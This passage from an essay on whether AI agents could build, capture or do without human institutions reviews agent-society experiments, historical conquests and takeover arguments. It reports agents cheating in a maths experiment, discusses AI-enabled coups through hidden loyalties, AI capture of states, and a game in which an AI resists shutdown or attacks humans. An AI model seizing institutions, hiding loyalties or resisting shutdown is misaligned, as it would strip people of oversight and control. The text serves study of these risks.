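Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, would probably class the Navier–Stokes group as a "coordinated hive-mind". They say a real society of agents needs four things: members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population that interacts over a long time. They think no group of AI agents has yet had all four.

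However, agents that share a task can still cheat. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools. They apparently met Greif and Kingston's condition that punishers be willing to act, but not the condition that they be able to.

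### Conventions without anyone in charge

Agents can form simple conventions without help. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a model into a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions, and the instructions never mentioned a wider group. With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

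The agents began as copies, but their choices soon diverged. In a simpler version with two letters, an agent almost always kept its letter if it matched its partner in the first interaction and almost always switched if it didn't, so copies acted differently depending on luck. The populations also favoured some letters over others, even where single agents had shown no preference at the start, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed how the group would behave.

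The models in that study are now old, and the game was easy. All the agents had the goal of matching, and no letter was worth more than another, so none had a reason to cheat, as when people agree which side of the road to drive on. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that the agents were too alike and the choice too simple for this to count as a society.

### Five copies and a fishery

Fishing from a shared lake is a harder test, because each agent gains from taking more while the group loses. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of language models kept the resource from running out in GovSim, the first well-known version of this test. In a related experiment, described in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could pay to punish those who did not contribute to a common fund. Models trained to reason at length opted out of punishing more often than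 other models and benefited from the others' contributions.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let AI agents make laws. In each community, five agents fished for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven units of fish a round. They could propose a law as a short computer program, preview its effects and vote on it. The simulation carried out any law that won a majority. Rehm ran 40 communities under each condition, five for each of eight models.

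After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake with a capacity of 100 can therefore supply 50 fish a round indefinitely, well above the 35 that five agents need. In the harsher versions, the capacity shrinks. The table gives the share of communities that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
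|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Lawmaking seems to have helped when fish were plentiful, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. Lawmaking made almost no difference when fish were scarce. A catch of 28 feeds four agents, so the smallest lake could support the group only if someone left or the group had savings to draw on. The agents often proposed laws that expelled a named member, but passed only 1.6% of them. Qwen 3.5 122B, a Chinese model, voted for its own bill 85% of the time when the preview showed that a peer would have to leave, and 3% of the time when Qwen itself would. This is strong evidence that copies don't automatically share aims.

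Other results suggest that what agents will agree to depends heavily on how it is presented. In a controlled replay, the same expulsion law won 8% of votes when the preview named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. Giving the community a reserve of 100 units at the start raised survival on the smallest lake to 27.5%, mostly without expulsions. Letting the models reason at length also raised it to 27.5%, but all the communities that survived did so by removing members.

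In one test, adding a single sentence to the instructions raised agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. *The Memory Curse* reports that the small model Mistral-7B cooperated almost all the time in three of the four games after researchers trained it to think further ahead. Informal norms change slowly among people, but these results suggest that a developer may be able to change an agent's norms with a sentence or a round of training. If norms are that easy to install, a group of agents with a single owner may need few other institutions. But anyone else who can write to those agents may be able to remove the norms just as easily, so outsiders would have little reason to rely on those norms.

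### A constitution with no police

Other researchers have had agents run a simulated town. In *Project Sid* (2024), 25 agents in the computer game Minecraft lived under a tax law and could vote to amend it, while three others campaigned for or against taxation. The agents paid the tax and adjusted their payments when a vote changed the rate. In a later simulation, *LLM Economist* (2025), regular votes on who should set taxes made outcomes more stable.

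In the towns of *Emergence World* (2026), agents could commit crimes, and they were given a constitution that they could amend with the votes of 70% of all agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a follow-up study, explains that the first season had a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but reports had no effect and nobody was punished. The results varied widely with the model. The town run by Grok lost all ten of its agents within four days. The GPT-5-mini town also lost all ten, but with little violence. The Gemini town kept all ten, though agents fought and destroyed property towards the end. A town with a mixture of models kept three.

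Towns with the same written constitution turned out very differently depending on who lived there. The history of borrowed law is similar, although one season is too little to tell how much of the difference was luck.

The follow-up study adds enforcement, which is simple in this setting because one party runs all the agents and the software that applies the rules. A platform can make a forbidden act impossible, whereas a human government can usually only punish it afterwards. Agents from rival companies have no such platform unless their owners agree on one and trust its operator. That agreement would itself be an institution, and at present humans would have to make it.

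### Telling institutions from imitation

Language models are trained on many constitutions and can write a plausible one on request, so a well-drafted rule is poor evidence that AI agents have built an institution. Moltbook, a social network on which every member is an AI agent, shows how much an institution's appearance can differ from how it functions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days in early 2026. The site had thousands of communities, a voting system and member profiles. But 91.4% of those who posted never returned to their own threads, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

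Most of this comes from how the agents worked. Every 30 minutes they fetched a checklist from the site and followed it. Limits on how often they could post changed their behaviour at once, but they ignored the advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist. They also kept no memory between sessions and had nothing to gain from taking part. Moltbook is therefore a good example of isomorphic mimicry but weak evidence of what agents with lasting goals would do.

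Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view in *MoltNet*, after following 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month. They found that agents responded strongly to social rewards, and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. The two studies may have measured different things, since agents can pick up a community's way of writing without forming relationships there. But the findings are hard to reconcile fully, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities had much the same mix of topics.

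Behaviour would be better evidence than text. Agents that have a real institution should keep a rule even when they would gain by breaking it, and some of them should punish those who break it even when doing so leaves them worse off. The rule should also persist after researchers delete every instruction that mentions it and replace the agents one at a time. An arbitrary rule, or one for a situation no human has faced, would make the test stronger, because the agents could not have copied it from their training text.

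The naming game meets the last of these conditions, but its agents had no reason to cheat. Rehm's laws took effect automatically, so they are better evidence of how agents vote than of whether they obey. In the first season of *Emergence World*, agents were tempted to break the rules and nothing enforced them, and two of the towns died out. A fuller test would, like the cash experiment in eastern Congo, examine what agents do once the rules no longer apply.

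## Could an AI take control of institutions that already exist?

AI agents have not yet built institutions that outlast the rules their developers set, but an AI that captured existing institutions would not need to build any. It would inherit trained staff, tax records and the public's habit of obeying officials. Human conquerors have often done the same. The Taliban kept the old finance ministry's systems, and the Americans governed Japan through its own cabinet. The Manchu conquest of China and British rule in India lasted much longer, so they are better evidence of what a few outsiders need to run someone else's state.

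### The Manchus and the Ming ministries

In April 1644 rebels took Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. Wu Sangui, a Ming general, then let the Manchus, a people from the north-east, through the pass he was guarding, and together they drove out the rebels. The Manchus founded the Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912. They probably numbered a few hundred thousand, in a country of well over 100 million.

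The Manchu conquerors kept the six Ming ministries and most of the officials who were willing to serve, and soon gave each ministry two heads, one Manchu and one Chinese. In 1646 they held the national civil service examination on the same Confucian texts as before. A student who had spent ten years preparing for a Ming career could still use that preparation for a Qing one, which gave educated families a reason to want the new dynasty to last.

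Around 1800, only about 1,300 county magistrates governed some 300 million people, or roughly 230,000 each. They relied on local clerks to collect taxes and on local landowners to keep order. But the Manchus did not rely entirely on the institutions they had captured. They stationed their own hereditary soldiers in the main cities, and later emperors moved the most important business to a small council at court.

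The conquest met some of its fiercest resistance after the Manchus made it visible in 1645 by ordering Chinese men, on pain of death, to shave their foreheads and wear a braid. Towns in the lower Yangtze that had already surrendered rose in revolt, and Qing troops massacred their inhabitants.

The Qing dynasty's allies also endangered it. Wu Sangui received a large domain in the south-west and kept his own army. When the emperor moved to take both away in 1673, Wu rebelled, and the war lasted eight years. In the 1850s the dynasty's hereditary soldiers could not defeat the Taiping rebels, so the court let Chinese officials raise armies and pay for them with local taxes on trade. Those armies saved the dynasty, but much of the power over soldiers and money passed to the provinces. In 1911 soldiers mutinied at Wuchang, one province after another declared independence, and the last emperor abdicated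 within months.

### A thousand British officials

In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company, a British trading company, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal. At first the Company left most of the work to Indian officials. It received the income but had little knowledge of the country or responsibility for it. It kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1769–70, while huge numbers of people died. In 1772 it took over the administration more directly.

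By 1901 the Indian Civil Service, which filled the senior posts, had about 1,000 members, nearly all of them British. The provinces under direct British rule had about 232 million people, so there was one such official for every 230,000, about the same ratio as in Qing China. Indian clerks, police and village headmen did most of the work. Another 62 million people lived under Indian princes, who kept their thrones on condition that they accept British advice and give up control of foreign policy.

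Indian taxes paid for all this, including the army. In early 1857 that army had more than five Indian soldiers for every British one. Most of the Bengal Army, its largest section, then mutinied or had to be disbanded. The British survived partly because their other two Indian armies mostly stayed loyal and new recruits from Punjab fought for them. Afterwards the British kept the ratio of Indian to British soldiers nearer two to one.

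Mohandas Gandhi concluded that the British held India because Indians cooperated with them. In his campaign of 1920–22, he asked Indians to leave government posts, schools and courts. Too few officials resigned to stop the government from working, and British rule lasted another 25 years. By the time it ended, about half of the senior civil service was Indian, a naval mutiny in 1946 had shown that the armed forces might not stay loyal, and Britain was short of money. Independent India kept the civil service under a new name, so the institution outlasted British control.

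### Venezuela since January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and left the rest of his government in place under an interim president, Delcy Rodríguez. Hours later the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, reportedly told her that the United States would attack government and military sites if she did not work with it. Runrun.es' *Claves* (2026) summarises this account from the *New York Times*, which cited anonymous sources.

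The United States exerts control mainly through Venezuela's oil money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry*, by the former American sanctions official Roxanna Vigil, estimates that the United States controlled exports worth about $8 billion in the first four months. Payments went first to an account in Qatar and later to the US Treasury. Rubio told Congress that Venezuela had agreed to submit a monthly budget request for the State Department to approve. Rodríguez needs the money to pay public employees, so Washington can influence thousands of offices without placing Americans in them.

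But whoever keeps an administration also keeps the people who run it. Vigil found the same elite still in power five months later and more than 400 political prisoners still in jail. *A seis meses de la extracción* (Fermín, 2026) reports that Rodríguez made more than 50 appointments in her first six months. She denies having given up any sovereignty (*Delcy Rodríguez insiste en que no ha cedido la soberanía de Venezuela*, ABC Color, 2026).

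The Americans can block Delcy Rodríguez more easily than they can replace her. In September the US Treasury stopped her from changing the board of the oil refiner Citgo (Mason 2026, *Venezuela*). By October Washington was backing a plan for her to declare the presidency vacant in 2027 (RTVE 2026, *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027*). Venezuela still had no election date on 3 December (Martinez 2026, *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date*). Eleven months is too short to call the arrangement a success or a failure, and neither government has published full accounts.

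### Replacing the people who could refuse

The Manchus, the British and, in Venezuela, the Americans all controlled a few essentials, such as money and armed force, and depended on local people for nearly everything else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Since any of them may refuse, no one person ever holds all the power. An AI able to do all these jobs could be loyal to a single leader.

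Davidson and his colleagues are mainly worried about people who use AI to seize power, such as heads of state, military officials and the executives of AI companies. They describe three ways AI would help such people. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that put the leader's orders first. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems and keep it hidden until the systems held important posts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and gain an advantage in planning, persuasion and weapons research. All three require AI that outperforms the best human experts in the relevant fields, and the first two also require governments or armies to put it in important roles.

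An unlawful order is less likely to succeed when more people must choose to obey it. Suppose an order needs 20 officials to carry it out, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is only about 12% (0.9²⁰). Now suppose 20 copies of one AI system replace the officials. Each copy also has a 90% chance of obeying, but the copies all respond alike, so the order has a 90% chance of succeeding.

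Officials do not decide independently, because each watches what the others do, and copies of a model can behave differently when their instructions differ. The point still holds if copies are more alike than people are. That similarity would also mean that a system trained to refuse unlawful orders could refuse them in every office at once. Much therefore depends on what developers train the systems to do when a leader's orders conflict with the law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes robot soldiers into service after training them to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone making clear which comes first.

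Forethought recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and that armies buy them from several suppliers. In the example above, four independent suppliers would cut the chance of success from 90% to about 66% (0.9⁴), which is still much weaker protection than 20 people gave.

A coup of this kind could also end with an AI in control, because systems that only appeared loyal could later remove the leader they had helped. That leader would be in the position of the Qing emperor when Wu Sangui rebelled, but would have no other generals to call on.

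### Could control pass without a coup?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody tried to take it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because none of them can run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Ideas need people to pass them on, so a belief that destroys its believers tends to die out. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

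In Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state, governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers historically had reason to provide schools and extend the vote. Elections are the visible part of people's influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think governments' everyday dependence on people may matter more. They then ask what would happen to three kinds of dependence if AI did the work.

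| What the state needs | How this gives people influence | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | A government has reason to keep its people healthy, educated and productive | More revenue comes from the profits of AI |
| Soldiers, police and spies | They can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government | Machines do the work, and surveillance stops protests early |
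| Lawmakers, judges and officials | They use their own judgment, and citizens can argue with them | AI drafts and interprets laws that few people can follow |

Governments would have strong reasons to make these changes. A country that kept people in every role might fall behind its rivals. AI systems could work day and night and apply rules more consistently than people do. A government might also prefer them because they would not take bribes or build a following. Each step could look like an improvement, with less crime and better services.

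At first people would lose influence only relative to AI. Citizens would still vote and politicians would still make decisions, but the politicians would depend on AI to advise them, draft laws and even explain what the law was. In the more extreme version, the state would act to preserve itself and treat people as an inconvenience. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen even if every AI system did what its users asked.

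They also doubt that one part of society could rescue another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes the AI companies to pay everyone an income. This remedy for losing economic power would give people enough to live on, but it would also make them more dependent on the government, which would no longer need their taxes.

Suppose repression would reduce what people produce by 10%, and a ruler values the extra control as much as 3% of the government's revenue. If people's work supplies 80% of that revenue, repression costs the ruler 8% of it, which is more than the control is worth to him. If their work supplies only 20%, the loss falls to 2% and repression becomes worthwhile. The threshold is 30%, below which the ruler gains from repression.

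Kulveit and colleagues' main real-world evidence is the *rentier state*, which relies more on income such as oil sales than on taxes. Such states tend to be less answerable to their citizens, but political scientists disagree about how much oil is to blame. Norway already had strong parties, courts and a free press when it found oil in 1969, and it remained a democracy, so it may matter whether these institutions exist before the oil money arrives. Retired people are another difficulty for the theory, because they do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies are often very careful to protect their pensions because they vote. This suggests that formal rights can protect people who are no longer economically useful, but it doesn't show that those rights would survive if almost everyone were in that position and the police were machines.

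The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving and spreading, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies as a common assumption in such scenarios. The argument requires AI that can replace people in nearly every important role, but not a sudden leap in ability.

### How much power would it take?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three losses that people might suffer. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they lack food, shelter or freedom. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity has little say in how civilisation develops, though people could still live comfortably.

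Bales points out that an AI could gain power without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes more powerful, and so do the patients. The usual argument that AI will take over is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems will seek it. That argument is about the power *to* do things, and it needs further steps to show that AI systems will seek power *over* people.

Whether an AI would try to take control of existing institutions depends partly on its aims. A system with a limited task, such as advising on one share trade in the next minute, would gain little from controlling a government. One that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or scale, might have reason to prevent any human interference. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have such unlimited aims.

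Whether an AI takes control of institutions also depends on its abilities. An AI that is too weak cannot take control of people, and one that can do every job itself and has nothing to fear from people gains little by controlling them. On this argument, an AI has reason to rule people only in a middle range of ability, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". By the same reasoning, a tax office or an army is worth capturing only while the AI still needs the work of the people in it or fears what they might do. That range may be narrow, AI may pass through it quickly, or some systems may stay in it for a long time.

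Even within that range, an AI might do better to trade with people or pay them wages than to use force, because people would probably retaliate, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Bales concludes that the most radical outcomes depend on very strong assumptions, namely that AI systems are far more capable than people, have unlimited aims, and succeed in acquiring enormous power. He finds the case for disempowerment fairly strong if those assumptions hold, but he considers the existing arguments for them speculative.

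AI has become far more capable since Bales wrote in April 2024, which makes his assumption about ability more plausible. That progress is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will have unlimited aims or whether force would serve them better than trade.

### What people can withhold

A captured institution works only if its staff keep working. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, and rebel troops seized the government quarter of Berlin, and the elected government fled. Senior civil servants refused to take Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. A general strike cut off transport, water and power. Kapp gave up after four days, even though he had the buildings and the soldiers.

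The strongest historical reason to doubt that an AI could simply take over a state is that officials and citizens might stop obeying if they discovered that an AI was giving the orders. If people obey because they expect others to, one public discovery could change everyone's expectations at once, as the Qing order for men to shave their foreheads did in the Yangtze towns in 1645.

The objection holds only if people notice the change and their work is still needed. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, there may be nothing definite to notice, since the same ministers sign the same kinds of documents. Forethought argues that AI workers could make strikes ineffective, and the general strike would have done Kapp far less harm if machines had run the power stations. Both conditions become harder to meet as governments automate, so refusal protects people best before they have handed over the work.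 Refusal can also fail without automation, as Gandhi's campaign did not bring down British rule in 1922.

An AI could also damage the institution it captured. The East India Company gained control of Bengal's revenue in 1765 but could not govern Bengal well. An AI that learned an agency's work from its manuals and files might miss the practical knowledge that staff never wrote down, and that knowledge would be lost for good if the staff left. But an AI inside an office could watch how people worked, which foreign advisers rarely had time to do. The AI might also settle for an agency that worked badly, as long as the agency still collected money or obeyed orders.

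### How much have governments handed over?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations will take longer to adopt AI than people in the AI industry expect. They distinguish what AI can do from how quickly organisations adopt it. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and methods of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

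The rapid progress of AI in mathematics since then is a poor test of this claim, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to change a law or retrain a workforce before using it. A benefits office, by contrast, has to deal with appeals, old databases and people who do not fit the categories. But slow adoption only delays the loss of control, and competition between countries could shorten the delay, especially in armies.

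The number of AI uses reported by 11 US federal agencies nearly doubled from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Uses of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282. These figures count projects, so a tool that summarises documents counts as much as one that helps to decide claims. They also predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how much work AI now does.

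Other governments have announced more ambitious plans. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates said it would use AI to help write and revise its laws. That September, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a computer-generated character called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would make tenders free of corruption. But the decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for Diella. You can tell little from such a title about who makes the decisions, and the appointment could easily be another case of form without function.

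Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government replaces human judgment with a technology much simpler than advanced AI. From 2015, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with an average of their yearly earnings and automatically demanded repayment where the two did not match. Staff had previously checked such cases by hand. The calculation was wrong for people whose income varied, and it had no basis in law, but the government demanded money from more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the scheme. Recipients, lawyers and journalists fought it for about four years. They won because the courts could still rule against the government, and ministers still had to obey.

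## Could an AI do without human institutions, and would it want to?

An AI that neither built nor captured institutions would need another way to get what they provide. People already use many of the obvious substitutes where courts are weak.

| What institutions provide | How an AI might get it otherwise | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Secure property | Keep copies of itself in many places, and hold money under secret keys | Buildings, chips and power that nobody seizes |
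| Enforcement of contracts | Demand payment in advance, or trade in instalments | Partners who want to go on trading |
| Settlement of disputes | Agree on an arbitrator beforehand | Someone who can make the loser pay |
| Cooperation between strangers | Check each partner's record | Identities that are hard to fake |
| Legitimacy | Pay people, or act through a human front | Money that people accept |

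Suppose a supplier delivers goods worth 100 in ten equal lots, and the buyer pays after each one. The buyer can steal at most 10 and would lose the benefit of the later lots, so neither side needs a judge. But this doesn't work for something like a power station, which is useless until it is complete.

### Merchants who avoid judges

The Maghribi traders punished cheats by refusing to deal with them. New York's diamond dealers developed a similar system, which the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Dealers sell valuable stones on a handshake, and members of the city's Diamond Dealers Club take their disputes to the club's own arbitrators. If a member ignores a ruling, the club can expel him and warn diamond exchanges around the world.

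The dealers still rely on the state. New York's courts enforce the arbitrators' rulings, and the police deal with robbers, who have no reputation in the trade to lose. The Maghribi traders also depended on Muslim rulers for safe ports and sound coins, and they may have used courts more than Greif thought. Jeremy Edwards and the historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the traders' letters show them using the courts and contain little evidence of collective boycotts. Greif rejected their reading.

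Reputation also works best in small groups. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who found that neighbours can settle disputes by informal norms because they deal with each other repeatedly. Formal law matters more once trade spreads among strangers, and Salib and Goldstein expect an economy of advanced AI to be very large and impersonal.

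### Courts from somewhere else

A company that distrusts a country's courts can write into its contracts that arbitrators in London or Singapore will settle any dispute. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitrators' rulings. The arbitrators have no police, so if the loser won't pay, the winner needs a national court to seize the loser's property. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague, acting under an investment treaty, ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia refused, and more than ten years later the shareholders were still asking courts in other countries to seize its assets.

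Dubai went further and imported a whole court system. Its financial centre, which opened in 2004, has its own commercial law, modelled on English common law. Its courts work in English, and many of their judges come from countries such as England and Singapore. International banks already knew this kind of law, and in the transplant data such familiarity is associated with better results.

But the United Arab Emirates had to amend its constitution before the centre could open, and federal criminal law still applies there. Anyone who wins a case in the enclave needs the ordinary Dubai courts to enforce the judgment against property elsewhere in Dubai. In 2021 Dubai's ruler abolished the enclave's arbitration institute by decree. An AI that used arrangements like these would likewise depend on some government to leave its computers and power supply alone, unless it could defend them itself.

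### Living off human infrastructure

Yudkowsky and Soares expect this dependence to be temporary. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* argues that a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms humans at practically all intellectual work) could "piggyback" on human infrastructure until it had something better. It could run on existing computers and take control of industrial machines. It could use today's robots to build better robot factories and existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people.

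That argument is about machines, which need organised people to keep them running, as the Afghan air force found when it lost its American contractors. A chip factory depends on technicians, suppliers in many countries, and the customs officers and banks that keep parts and wages moving. If an AI seized the factory by force, the workers might flee and deliveries might stop.

The AI may not have to seize anything, though. The Americans in Kabul and Baghdad needed institutions to do something new, whereas an AI with money only needs the power company to keep selling electricity, which the company can do without knowing what the AI wants. The law does not currently treat AI agents as persons who can sue, but Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that several websites already let AI agents hire people to act for them. The piggyback argument therefore applies quite well to institutions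 while the AI behaves like an ordinary customer, but badly if the AI is in open conflict with people, since the conflict would disrupt the institutions it was using.

An AI has reason to keep wages, contracts and electricity markets working until it is self-sufficient, whatever it intends to do later. Nobody knows how long that period would last. An AI that could make 990 of the 1,000 things a chip factory needs would still depend on people for the other ten, though it could stockpile some of those. Because an AI would have this reason whatever its intentions, its respect for the law during this period is weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

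### A promise to defend the weak

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care less about what future machines value and more about sharing a law with them. He compared this to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has little work to offer, so whether the inhabitants respect property matters much more than their opinions on most other things. If machines kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings even after their work had lost its value. Dwarkesh Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* similarly argues that shares, and any basic income that governments fund by taxing AI, would be worthless if the present system of law and property collapsed.

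The researcher Katja Grace, who at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, suggested why powerful machines might keep a law that protects the powerless. She treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone whom a smaller group tries to rob. Breaking that commitment is risky because the plotters must recruit a majority before somebody reports them. It also sets a precedent that could later be used to rob the plotters themselves.

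Suppose that robbing humans would gain each AI 10, and that each AI owns property worth 100. If r is the chance that it later loses that property as a result, joining the robbery pays only when

10 > 100r, that is, when r < 10%.

If the victims were an arbitrary group, each AI might well put r above 10% and refuse. If the victims were only humans, the AIs could treat the robbery as a special case and put r close to zero. Grace therefore thought that people would be safer among many kinds of machines and human-machine mixtures than on one side of an obvious line, and that separate laws for people and machines would be especially dangerous.

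Grace's argument does not apply to an AI that is stronger than everyone else combined, because it needs no allies. Three AIs that together matched the rest of the world would also find it much easier to conspire than millions would. Grace was unsure how much of today's stability comes from human empathy, which machines might lack.

Hanson's contrast between law and values is also less sharp than it looks, because law can replace shared values only where someone can enforce it. An AI that obeys the law even when it could profit from breaking it unnoticed has a value that somebody had to instil.

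### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law should give AIs a reason to cooperate. Today an AI is its developer's property, and the developer can turn it off or retrain it if it has goals people don't want. An AI with such goals has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to turn it off. In an earlier draft of their article, they used invented numbers to illustrate this conflict.

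| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. A treaty would not help, because whoever broke it could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. But a court can enforce an ordinary sale, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. If each sale is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 sales are worth more than a successful attack, which is worth 5,000. Peace then becomes a stable outcome, though mutual attack remains stable too, as relying on the elders does in the example of the court.

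This model assumes that trade can go on indefinitely. Suppose instead that after each sale there is a chance s that no more will follow. The expected number of sales is then 1/s, and their total value is 3/s, so peace is worth more than attacking only when

3/s > 5,000, that is, when s < 0.06%.

Salib and Goldstein write that valuing future gains less would generally just increase the number of sales needed. But if s is above 0.06%, no number of sales is enough. The model does even worse if both sides know which useful sale will be the last. Each then has a reason to attack just before that sale, which gives the other a reason to attack sooner, and so on back to the first sale. A real economy might involve billions of sales, so 1,667 may not be hard to reach, and much more depends on how long the AI expects to need people.

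Salib and Goldstein think that an AI could need human institutions for a long time, even if it were better than people at every task. They compare such an AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI that was short of chips might similarly pay people to look after its servers so that it could use every chip for something more valuable.

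The argument fails if the AI is short of something that people need to live. An AI short of energy might do better to take the world's power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark". Even where some trade is worthwhile, people might not earn enough to live on.

They also argue that war is wasteful. If it destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting, and both would do better to agree on a split. But by the same calculation, people could expect very little from a deal with a much stronger AI. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war destroys only 1%, it can expect about 98% from fighting (0.99 × 0.99), so it would accept peace only if people got about 2% or less.

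Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal cannot restrain an AI that could defeat humans while losing almost nothing. They would also deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves freely, because either could quickly upset the balance of power.

### Could AIs keep the law and leave people out?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs could have a reason to respect people's property even if they did not want human labour. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would suffer badly. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone.

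Assadi sees three ways this could fail. A single AI might dominate everyone else, a group of AIs might coordinate far better than people can, or AIs might settle on the rule that only AIs can own things.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts the last of these if several AIs share power. It points out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. AIs could likewise respect each other's property and ignore ours without contradiction. They might inspect each other's minds before making a deal, or together build a new AI that both sides trusted. People could not take part, because they could not tell a fair design from a trick. Assadi doubts that AIs could read each other's networks well enough, and points out that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built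 AI.

Cherokee history is a problem for Assadi's argument. By 1830 the Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia gave the land to settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee west. Thousands died during the removal. Property rights among white Americans survived, apparently because the settlers saw a clear line between themselves and the Cherokee, which is the danger Grace described.

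Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee also hurt the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers. This harm did not prevent the removal. He notes that the British left much property in India with its owners, and expects AIs to behave more like this if they join the economy gradually and in many forms. But the Cherokee had traded with their neighbours for generations, so gradual contact alone is not enough.

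### When AIs help to write the law

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, describes three roles AI can have in law, rather than assuming that it must either obey human law or ignore it. In his example, a start-up founder gives most of the work to AI agents. An agent that collects data from websites may break their terms of use, so in practice it is a *subject* of law. If it buys data under a contract and seeks a refund when nothing arrives, it becomes a *consumer* of law. AI is also becoming a *producer* of law. In 2023, a Brazilian city used it to draft legislation.

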